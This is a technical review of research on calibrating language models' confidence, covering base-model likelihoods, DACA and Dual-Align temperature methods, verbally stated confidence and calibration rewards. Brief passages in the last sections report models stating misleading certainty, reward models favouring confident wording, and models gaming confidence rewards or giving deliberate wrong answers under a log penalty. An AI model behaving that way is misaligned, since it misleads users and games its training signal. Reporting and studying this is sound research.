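Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested a similar idea in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* and did measure AUROC. One model generates an answer, a second model processes it, and the score is based on the geometric mean of the second model's token probabilities. On MMLU, the score's average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty.

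Results on TriviaQA were mixed. When Llama 3 8B read answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.938, compared with 0.851 for the small model's own token probabilities. But when it read answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.748, below the 0.793 for Qwen's own token probabilities. The Brier scores showed a similar pattern, with a clear gain on MMLU but no consistent gain on open questions. However, all of Gorbett and Jana's models were tuned, and most pairs came from different families. A base model shares its pretraining with the model tuned from it, so it may also share more of that model's mistakes.

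Even on its own output, a base model's confidence isn't always a better guide to correctness than a tuned model's. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of two coding models. Tuning raised both models' confidence in programs that failed their tests. Yet for DeepSeek-Coder, it also made confidence better at separating passing programs from failing ones, raising the AUROC from below 0.5 to about 0.57.

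BaseCal's approach did poorly in its most direct independent test. Zollo and colleagues used base models to score five Qwen3 reasoning models, a type of model that Tan and colleagues had left for future work. The failure on GSM8K's school math problems extended to all five of their datasets. The average AUROC for each reasoning model was between 0.34 and 0.43, worse than chance, when the base model scored the full response, and between 0.46 and 0.51, about chance, when it scored the final answer without the reasoning. On TriviaQA, where BaseCal had done well with ordinary chat models, the AUROC was 0.357 for the full response and 0.504 for the final answer alone. Using the share of 100 sampled answers that agreed with the given answer as the confidence score reached an AUROC of 0.894.

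Zollo and colleagues suspect that long reasoning is too unlike the base model's training text for the base model's probabilities to reflect correctness. Their set-up also differed from Tan and colleagues' in other respects, such as using a geometric mean, so their result doesn't contradict BaseCal's figures for short, direct answers. But it shows that the method can't be assumed to work for models that reason first.

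One of these results also shows that a calibration figure can be misleading without a measure of ranking. On WebQuestions, the base model's scores for full responses had a lower calibration error than the sampling method (0.136 compared with 0.204, in the squared variant of the ECE), but their AUROC was only 0.429, compared with 0.718 for the sampling method.

### When the models prefer different answers

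BaseCal tends to give a low score to any answer that the base model would not have chosen, which helps if post-training introduced a mistake but hurts if it corrected one. In *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the median pair of base and tuned models chose different options on 28.9% of the medical exam questions in MedMCQA and 46.7% of the math word problems in MathQA. *SupportCal* fits a temperature and doesn't test BaseCal, but it found that matching the base model too closely on questions where the two models disagree can make the tuned model underconfident.

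Whether the base model is better calibrated can depend on how the scores are computed. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compares BioMistral, a biomedical model, with an instruction-tuned model. BioMistral was better calibrated when scored by summed log-probabilities (ECE of 0.117 versus 0.270), but worse when scored by the average log-probability per token (0.259 versus 0.041). BaseCal also uses averages, but of probabilities rather than log-probabilities.

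### What the linear map shows

Tan and colleagues conclude from BaseCal-Proj that post-training doesn't entirely destroy the information needed for calibration, since a linear map can recover it from the tuned model's hidden states. A three-layer network was only slightly better on average, with an ECE of 0.123 over three datasets compared with 0.138 for the linear map. It did worse for Llama on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.153 compared with 0.039.

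Other research also supports the view that much of the base model's internal structure survives post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B that separates true statements from false ones. For statements about cities, a classifier built from the base model's hidden states was 95.9% accurate on the tuned model's states, compared with 94.7% for a classifier built from the tuned model's own states. Across six datasets, the two classifiers' accuracies never differed by more than four points. This suggests that information related to truth survives post-training in much the same form, at least for simple statements, but it doesn't show whether the tuned model's confidence matches its accuracy.

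BaseCal-Proj's linear map could also lower the ECE just by undoing a general sharpening of the chat model's probabilities, without recovering anything specific to each answer. If both models had the same output layer, setting the map's matrix $W$ to the identity matrix divided by $T$ would have exactly the effect of a temperature of $T$.

Tan and colleagues also ran DACA, which uses a single temperature, on MMLU, and the results provide a partial test. Compared with DACA, BaseCal-Proj had a lower ECE for Llama (0.034 compared with 0.047), a higher one for Qwen (0.089 and 0.070), and about the same for Olmo 2 (0.053 and 0.056). Its Brier score was clearly better for Llama (0.150 compared with 0.180), somewhat better for Olmo 2, and slightly worse for Qwen. The map may therefore recover more than a temperature can, but not in every model.

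An experiment with the training loss also suggests that general sharpness matters. Tan and colleagues trained some maps to match only the direction of the base model's hidden state, not its length. Multiplying a hidden state by a number multiplies its logits by the same number, so a wrong length acts like a wrong temperature. These maps had an ECE between 0.50 and 0.61 on TriviaQA, but on MMLU they were better calibrated than the standard maps for all three models, so length seems to matter much more for open answers.

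Some of the recovered information may not come from the tuned model. The map learns from the base model's hidden states and uses the base model's output layer, and both could supply general information about how confident the base model usually is. A useful control would train the same kind of map from an unrelated model's hidden states. If that worked equally well, the original result would provide little evidence about what survives post-training.

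The result also doesn't explain why the tuned model is overconfident. Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which adjust a model's confidence with little effect on which token ranks first. These neurons were largely the same in the base and tuned models, so they don't explain the difference in confidence. Since the training target is the base model's hidden state, even a perfect map would only reproduce BaseCal-ReEval, including its error of 0.246 on Natural Questions.

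## Correcting a chat model's confidence with base-model probabilities

BaseCal replaces the tuned model's confidence with a score from the base model. Other methods rescale the tuned model's own probabilities with a temperature and use the base model only to choose that temperature. Choosing a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, but these methods use the base model's probabilities instead of the answers. Once the temperature is set, the tuned model can run without the base model.

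### Matching the base model on every question

For a question with $k$ lettered options, the base model gives option $i$ a probability $p_i$. The tuned model gives it a logit $g_i$, which becomes a probability $q_i(T)$ at temperature $T$. The simplest method chooses the $T$ that minimizes the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q(T))$, averaged over many questions.

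Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tried matching tuned models' confidence to that of their base models and found that this made the tuned models underconfident. They trace the problem to questions on which the two models choose different options. Suppose the base model gives option A 60% and option B 20%, and the tuned model chooses B. Matching pulls the tuned model's confidence in B towards 20%. But tuned models are usually more accurate than their base models, so in such cases B is probably right more than 20% of the time.

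Their Proposition 3.2 puts a number on this. If the base model is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. A tuned model with the same average confidence is then off by the difference between the two accuracies. Where the models agree, they are right equally often, so the whole difference comes from the share of questions $\pi$ on which they disagree:

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence} = \pi\,(a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}),$$

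where $a_{\text{tuned}}$ and $a_{\text{base}}$ are the accuracies on those questions alone. (The published formula averages over all questions instead, which counts $\pi$ twice.) If the models disagree on 20% of questions, and the tuned model gets 55% of these right and the base model 30%, the tuned model ends up underconfident by 5 points.

This error is fairly small. In the six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU, tuning raised accuracy by 1.5 to 8.6 points, always less than the tuned model's ECE, so matching on every question should still help a good deal. But *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that it only lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on MMLU from 0.108 to 0.103. Minimizing the KL divergence can raise the temperature much further than matching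 the average confidence would.

### Can disagreement make the temperature infinite?

Proposition 3.3 of the 2025 paper makes the stronger claim that if the base model gives the tuned model's chosen option a probability below $1/k$, the best temperature for that question is infinite, which would make all the options equally likely. The claim is true for two options but false for more than two.

Setting the derivative of the KL divergence to zero gives the condition for the best temperature:

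$$\sum_i q_i(T)\,g_i = \sum_i p_i\,g_i .$$

Both sides are averages of the tuned model's logits. The left side weights them by the tuned model's probabilities and falls from the highest logit towards the unweighted average as $T$ rises. The right side weights them by the base model's probabilities and doesn't depend on $T$. The best temperature is therefore infinite only if the base-weighted average is no higher than the unweighted average.

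With two options, the best temperature is infinite exactly when the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability of 50% or less. With four, it can be finite even when the base model gives that choice only 10%. For example, suppose the tuned logits are (10, 9, 0, 0) and the base probabilities are (0.1, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01). The proposition implies an infinite temperature, but the base-weighted average of the logits is 8.92, above their plain average of 4.75, so the best temperature is finite, at about 3.6.

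| Temperature | Tuned model's probabilities | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.96 |
| 3.6 | 0.530, 0.402, 0.034, 0.034 | 0.50 |
| Infinite | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.95 |

The models differ on the first two options, but both assign almost no probability to the last two. Flattening the distribution completely would waste half of the probability on those last two options.

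The proof in the paper's Appendix C does not cover this case. It shows that the cross-entropy grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero and tends to $\log k$ as $T$ grows, but it assumes what it needs to prove, that the cross-entropy decreases everywhere in between. In the example, the cross-entropy falls until $T = 3.6$ and then rises.

The weaker claim that disagreement raises the best temperature, sometimes without limit, is still true. Moving base probability from the tuned model's top option to any other option lowers the right side of the condition, which raises the best temperature. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature for the chat model Yi 1.5 9B using only disagreement questions from two MMLU subjects, the temperature climbed steadily to a very high value. On a mixture of questions, the temperature stays finite if the base-weighted average is above the plain average overall,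 but it can still be far too high.

### DACA: using only the questions on which the models agree

The 2025 paper's remedy is Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), the method that Tan and colleagues compared with BaseCal on MMLU. It works as follows:

1. Give both models the same multiple-choice questions, without answers, and record their probabilities for the option letters.
2. Drop every question on which their top options differ.
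3. On the remaining questions, find the temperature that minimizes the average KL divergence.
4. Apply this temperature to the tuned model's logits on all new questions, including those on which the base model would have disagreed.

The second step relies on the fact that two models are equally accurate on questions to which they give the same answers. If the base model is calibrated on those questions, its average confidence gives the tuned model's accuracy on them without an answer key.

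But a base model that is calibrated overall may not be calibrated on the questions where the tuned model agrees with it, because agreement is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. The tuned model agrees on 80 of them, and 64 of those shared answers are right. On the other 20, the base model is right only 6 times. Its 70% confidence is too low for the shared answers, which are right 80% of the time, so DACA would choose a temperature that is too high for those questions. The same temperature could be too low for the questions where the models disagree, which are probably harder. These errors may partly cancel in an average.

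DACA did well on MMLU all the same. The table gives the ECE averaged over the test's 57 subjects.

| Tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

For Gemma, the best alternative that needed no labels was averaging the model's probabilities over different orders of the options, which gave 0.139. Asking the model for its confidence gave 0.255, which was worse than no correction.

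A method without labels can beat one with labels when the labels are few, because a small set gives a noisy estimate of the best temperature. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject on a small validation set. The base model supplies a whole distribution for each question, which probably makes the fit more stable. Small samples also inflate the ECE itself. With ten answers in each of ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance alone, so some of the remaining error in the table may be noise.

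The corrected ECE is lower on larger sets of questions. On the medical exam questions in MedMCQA, DACA reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's ECE from 0.266 to 0.017, while correction using labels reduced it to 0.018. DACA did less well with a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, reducing its ECE on the word problems in MathQA from 0.152 to 0.075, while correction using labels reduced it to 0.030.

In an experiment with three checkpoints of Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the uncorrected ECE on MedMCQA was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. DPO therefore made this model's calibration clearly worse, while the last stage barely changed it. DACA lowered the ECE to between 0.046 and 0.060 at all three checkpoints.

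The results for open questions are much weaker than they look. DACA needs a fixed list of options, so Luo and colleagues had models judge their own answers to TruthfulQA with "Yes" or "No" and applied the method to those two probabilities. The ECE of the tuned Qwen2.5 32B fell from 0.310 to 0.052. But its Brier score after the correction was 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 50% for every answer, so the corrected confidence was almost calibrated but practically useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For three of the other five models, the ECE stayed at 0.17 or higher.

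### Borrowing another developer's base model

OpenAI has not released the base version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used base models from other companies. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070. With Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, the ECE fell to 0.078 and 0.080, respectively. With the same three base models, DACA reduced DeepSeek-V3's ECE from 0.205 to between 0.067 and 0.071.

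An unrelated base model is no use for measuring the gap, but choosing a temperature requires much less information. Gemma and GPT-4o are equally accurate on the questions to which they give the same answer, regardless of their training data. If Gemma's confidence is roughly right on those questions, it is also a rough guide to how confident GPT-4o should be.

This also limits what the experiment shows about pretraining. Three base models from different companies produced nearly the same correction, so sharing an origin with the tuned model doesn't seem to matter much here. Perhaps any sensible temperature would have removed most of the error. One could check by applying a temperature that suits another chat model to GPT-4o, such as the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used, and measuring how much DACA improves on it.

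Borrowing a base model still requires a service that reports the probabilities of the option letters. A small base model will probably agree with a much stronger chat model mainly on easier questions, which makes the temperature less reliable for hard ones.

### Confidence drift and process drift

DACA ignores every question on which the models disagree, and these can make up a large part of a dataset, as they did in *SupportCal*. Dual-Align, the method in the 2026 follow-up, is designed to use these questions too.

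It begins by comparing the two models layer by layer. Each layer of a language model updates the hidden state, and the output layer normally uses only the final version. The logit lens technique applies the output layer to the earlier versions as well, which gives a provisional probability for each option at every layer. Luo and colleagues measured the distance between the base and tuned models at each layer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence that runs from 0 (identical) to 1.

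One paper compares Llama 3.1 8B with its tuned version on MMLU. When the models chose the same answer, they stayed close across the layers, but the tuned model ended with higher confidence, which the paper calls confidence drift. When they chose different answers, they were close in the early layers and then separated sharply at an intermediate layer, which the paper calls process drift. Some separation is inevitable when the final answers differ, so the informative finding is that it happens suddenly and partway through.

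Dual-Align finds the layer $l^*$ at which the divergence jumps most. From there to the last layer $L$, it takes the logit $v^l$ of the predicted option at each layer, turns these logits into weights that add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the weights:

$$w^l(T) = \frac{e^{v^l/T}}{\sum_{j=l^*}^{L} e^{v^j/T}}, \qquad S(T) = -\sum_{l=l^*}^{L} w^l(T)\log w^l(T).$$

The paper's name for $S$ is inferential stability entropy. If $d$ is the size of the jump in divergence, the loss for one question is

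$$(1-d)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q(T)) + d\,\bigl(S_{\text{tuned}}(T) - S_{\text{base}}\bigr)^2 .$$

The first term of the loss matches the models' final probabilities, and the second matches their entropies. The second term gets more weight when the models diverge more sharply. Minimizing the average loss over unlabeled questions gives a single temperature for all of them.

In Luo and colleagues' formula, entropy is highest when the logits are equal at every layer and low when the logit at one layer far exceeds the others. They interpret low entropy the opposite way, as a sign that the model commits to an answer early and then holds the same confidence through the later layers. For three layers with logits of 10, 14 and 20, the entropy is 0.02 out of a possible 1.10. A temperature of 4 raises it to 0.68, so the second term is another way of choosing a temperature. The tuned Qwen2.5 14B had unusually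 low entropies, so matching its base model requires a temperature above 1.

The paper also proves that the mismatch in entropy, plus a constant, sets an upper limit on a form of calibration error. The proof assumes that the right temperature for each question depends only on the base model's entropy, which is close to assuming that the method works. The constant can also be large. The case for Dual-Align therefore rests on its measured ECE:

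| Tuned model | Test | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MMLU | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedMCQA | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MedMCQA | 0.269 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedMCQA | 0.371 | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.069 |

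Dual-Align had a lower ECE than DACA in all six comparisons, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The advantage is largest for Gemma 3 27B, where DACA did surprisingly badly. In the 2025 paper, a variant of DACA with a separate adjustment for each option reduced the same model's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.289 to 0.048. For Llama on MMLU, the researchers tried four wordings of the prompt, and the table shows the one on which DACA did worst. With the other three, DACA's ECE was 0.051 to 0.064 and Dual-Align's was 0.014 to 0.034.

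Tests of the separate parts, again with Llama on MMLU, support using both terms. The entropy term alone gave an ECE of 0.061. Applying the KL term to agreement questions and the entropy term to disagreement questions gave 0.055, and the weighted combination gave 0.029. Searching for the layer where the models separate seems less important. Starting at a fixed point three quarters of the way through the model gave 0.028, about the same as the full method, although starting earlier was worse.

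### What one temperature cannot do

DACA and Dual-Align both adjust confidence with a single temperature, which never changes a model's top answer. If post-training replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the correction may lower the model's confidence in the wrong answer but won't restore the right one.

A single temperature also can't identify one overconfident reply. Suppose the tuned model gives its answers to two questions 97% each, with 1% for each of the other three options. The base model gives the first answer 95% and the second 40%, which is a good reason to check the second. At a temperature of 2.5, both of the tuned model's probabilities fall to about 68%. The base model's 40% affected the choice of temperature, but only as part of an average over all the questions. BaseCal would at least give the two answers different scores.

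With more than two options, a temperature can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence without using any new information about them. For example, one question's options might have probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0, and another's 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12. The top answer to the second question starts with the higher confidence. At a temperature of 2, its confidence falls to 0.43, while the first's falls only to 0.55, because the second question's remaining probability was spread over more options.

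The Brier scores show that a better choice of temperature gains little. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Dual-Align lowered the score from 0.461 to 0.441, the same score that temperature scaling with labels reached. These values are higher than in the usual version of the score because they add up the errors for all four options. Any further improvement would have to come from treating some questions differently from others.

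Different subjects also need different temperatures, so the DACA experiments on MMLU used a separate one for each of the 57 subjects. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, regard this as a basic weakness of temperature scaling, since a temperature that suits one dataset often fails on another. They instead fine-tune the model with an objective that discourages overly concentrated predictions. Methods based on a base model make it easy to fit a new temperature, because a new subject requires only new questions, but someone still has to notice that the subject has changed.

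## Experiments on confidence stated in words

BaseCal and DACA correct token probabilities, but chatbot users read phrases such as "I'm certain" or "90%". These phrases need not match the probability that either the tuned model or its base version assigns to the answer.

### Asking for confidence and scoring the reply

A one-stage prompt asks for an answer and a probability in the same reply, while a two-stage prompt asks for the answer first and the confidence in the next turn. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They also asked models for several guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. Later studies, including BaseCal, reuse their prompts.

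Researchers can compare stated numbers directly with accuracy, but they must first convert words to probabilities. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They took each phrase's probability either from a survey of 123 people or from the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on separate questions. For Llama 2 70B on TruthfulQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.376 with the survey values and 0.047 with the accuracy values. The model's phrases could be matched to suitable probabilities, but readers who took them at their ordinary meaning would have been badly misled.

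### Why stated confidence differs from both probabilities

Token confidence and base likelihood both come from the probability of the answer. A stated "90%" is text the model generates in addition to the answer, and it depends on how assistants in the training data talk about certainty.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and token confidence in 30 base and tuned models on eight sets of questions with fixed options. The correlation between the two across individual questions averaged only 0.135. One reason is that many models state their confidence within a narrow range. If a model rates its confidence 9 or 10 out of 10 on nearly every question, that rating can't follow changes in its token confidence.

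In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found one direction in the hidden states of the base model Qwen2.5 7B that predicted how often the model would answer correctly, and another that predicted the confidence it would state. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this figure alone shows only that the two signals don't share a direction.

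A second experiment is stronger evidence that stated confidence can change separately. Miao and Ungar took the direction for stated confidence from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added or subtracted it in the tuned version. The tuned model's average stated confidence, normally 88%, ranged from 11% to 96%. The base model therefore had a mechanism for stating confidence, and at least part of it remained after post-training.

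Stated confidence can still contain useful information. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), models form an internal assessment while they answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and retrieve it later. This assessment explains a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain, so stated confidence may sometimes be a better guide than the probability of the answer.

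### Stated numbers compared with the model's own probabilities

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their semantic confidence, estimated from ten answers per question. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all trained with RLHF, on trivia questions, science questions and TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. They used semantic confidence for the comparison because most of these models didn't provide token probabilities. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the five models.

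| Questions | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.106 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| SciQ | 0.228 | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.428 | 0.382 | 0.256 |

(Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared errors, so these figures may not be comparable with those from other studies.)

Asking a model for one guess and its probability beat sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, but the average gain on SciQ was tiny. Asking for four guesses helped much more on that set. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

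Much of the gain came from lower confidence rather than better discrimination between right and wrong answers. After the researchers fitted a temperature using known answers, GPT-4's Brier score on SciQ was 0.186 with sampling and 0.185 with four stated guesses. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence still scored clearly better, at 0.245 compared with 0.362 for sampling.

The BaseCal experiments used a prompt from Tian and colleagues on smaller, newer models. Tan and colleagues compared stated confidence with the average token probability of the answer. Each cell shows the ECE for token confidence, then for stated confidence.

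| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173, 0.177 | 0.341, 0.289 | 0.212, 0.205 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453, 0.269 | 0.556, 0.472 | 0.440, 0.203 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383, 0.357 | 0.449, 0.398 | 0.364, 0.254 |
| SQuAD | 0.526, 0.360 | 0.601, 0.480 | 0.446, 0.296 |
| MMLU | 0.107, 0.201 | 0.257, 0.197 | 0.247, 0.153 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 13 of 15 cases, but the size of its advantage was unpredictable. On Natural Questions, it more than halved Olmo's ECE but reduced Qwen's by only 15%. On MMLU, it nearly doubled Llama's ECE. Even when its ECE was lower, stated confidence was often far from accurate.

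The result also depends on the stage of post-training. On TriviaQA, Olmo 2's token confidence was better calibrated than its stated confidence after SFT. In the final model, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated, as its ECE had fallen from 0.300 to 0.205 while the calibration of token confidence had worsened. Tan and colleagues attribute the instability to differences in how well models follow instructions.

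The prompt affects ranking as well as calibration. In Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token confidence had 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers. So the 2023 result doesn't show that a model's stated confidence is generally more reliable than its probabilities.

A base model's stated confidence isn't a good reference either. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.191 in base models and 0.287 in tuned ones. The base models did better, but their stated confidence was still much less well calibrated than their token probabilities usually are on multiple-choice questions. The case for using a base model as a check therefore depends on its likelihoods.

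### Where assertive wording comes from

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave nine chat models 284 questions from MMLU. Without special instructions, the models expressed certainty or doubt in no more than about 5% of their answers. When prompted to express either, six of the nine used emphatic phrases significantly more often than hedges. Across all models, 47% of the emphatic answers were wrong.

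An answer with no expression of certainty can also seem confident, so a chat model can mislead people about its certainty without claiming to be certain. In a related experiment, 25 people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, then decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time after an emphatic opening and almost as often after a plain one such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

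To find when in training this style begins, Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF model used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in a similar way.

The researchers then used an open reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, phrased in common ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The usual formula for reward models turns a difference in score $d$ into a predicted preference of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If these scores follow it, the model would predict that people prefer an emphatic answer to a hedged one 94% of the time, and a plain answer to a hedged one more than 99% of the time. Training on such a reward would discourage hedging, and would favour emphatic answers if the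 prompt required the model to express its confidence.

Human preferences in the reward model's training data were much milder. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators were biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of emphasis. But this comparison doesn't control for quality, and hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

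In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from a test set for reward models and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two versions of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, even if people had rejected the response. When a good response had low confidence and a bad one had high confidence, the models chose the bad response much more often than before the scores were added.

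Because of this bias, preference training can directly raise stated confidence. A model can earn more reward by writing "Confidence: 9" instead of "Confidence: 3" without changing its answer or the answer's probability. Leng and colleagues also compared two pairs of models from before and after preference training. On a multiple-choice test, the earlier versions stated a wide range of confidence levels, while the later ones mostly used the top of the scale.

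### The same answer from the assistant and the user

The chat format itself affects a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six tuned models MMLU questions with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. They tested all four options of each question and measured confidence in three ways: as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

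The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The last two columns show the average increase in confidence and in ECE. The first three columns of figures show the average ECE over the six pairs in a separate comparison of base and tuned models.

| Measure | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template | Confidence, own answer | ECE, own answer |
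|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | +0.158 | +0.098 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 | +0.181 | +0.179 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | +0.268 | +0.261 |

Moving the answer into the assistant's turn raised the stated percentage by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, showed increases of 8 to 22 points across the three measures. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

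They suggest that a model assumes it must have had a reason to give any answer that appears in its own turn. That would often be sensible, since an answer the model chose is right more often than a random option. In this experiment, however, the researchers supplied all four options, including those the model would not have chosen. Its confidence in the four should add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% for its "own" answers and from 135% to 243% for the user's.

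The forced answers don't explain the whole effect, because it also appeared when the models had generated the answers, on school math problems and other open questions. Part of the effect may come from wording, because the percentage prompt used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the versions differed in more than the speaker.

Kim and Kang's results suggest that a model's stated confidence depends more on how an answer is presented than on what it says. They always placed the answer where the model would normally write its own, and varied which model had written it. Models gave their own wrong answers only 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions.

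As with token probabilities, most of the increase in ECE comes from the changed weights rather than the chat format. For stated percentages, the weights account for nearly three quarters of it. The format also matters, since the same weights produce much lower confidence when the answer comes from the user. This effect is largely learned, because training gives the markers for each speaker their meaning.

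An overconfident "95%" in a chat is therefore weak evidence that post-training has damaged the model's ability to estimate its own reliability. To improve calibration, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the model's answer in a user message and asking for its confidence there. Without retraining, this often brought calibration close to the base model's level when confidence was elicited from both models in the same way. However, the base model is itself poorly calibrated when confidence is given as a percentage.

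### Training models to state accurate confidence

The early study *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* showed that a base model can learn to state useful confidence levels. The training data were about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with GPT-3's answers. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem.

The researchers then tested the model on unfamiliar types of problem, and the training transferred to some but not others. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the 0.374 for the untrained model's token probabilities. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, worse than the token probabilities (0.104) and about the same as a constant guess (0.153).

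Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence directly, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* does by subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the idea of answering only above a confidence target $t$. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let an answer earn $c - t$ points. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, multiplied by $1-t$. A model with stated confidence $q$ answers whenever $t < q$, so its total over all targets is

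$$\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = qc - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[c-(q-c)^2\right].$$

This is half of correctness minus the Brier penalty. Rewarding good decisions at every level of risk is therefore equivalent to rewarding accurate answers with accurate confidence.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can encourage deliberate errors. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating that confidence honestly earns an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. The model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average. Proper scoring doesn't remove every problem, though. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploited confidence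 rewards on practical datasets.

Leng and colleagues tried to correct preference training without using known answers. One of their methods retrains the reward model to give chosen responses higher scores when they state high confidence, and rejected responses higher scores when they state low confidence. It lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE on school math problems by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary RLHF. However, the method relies on preference labels, so stated confidence will be accurate only to the extent that people prefer correct answers.

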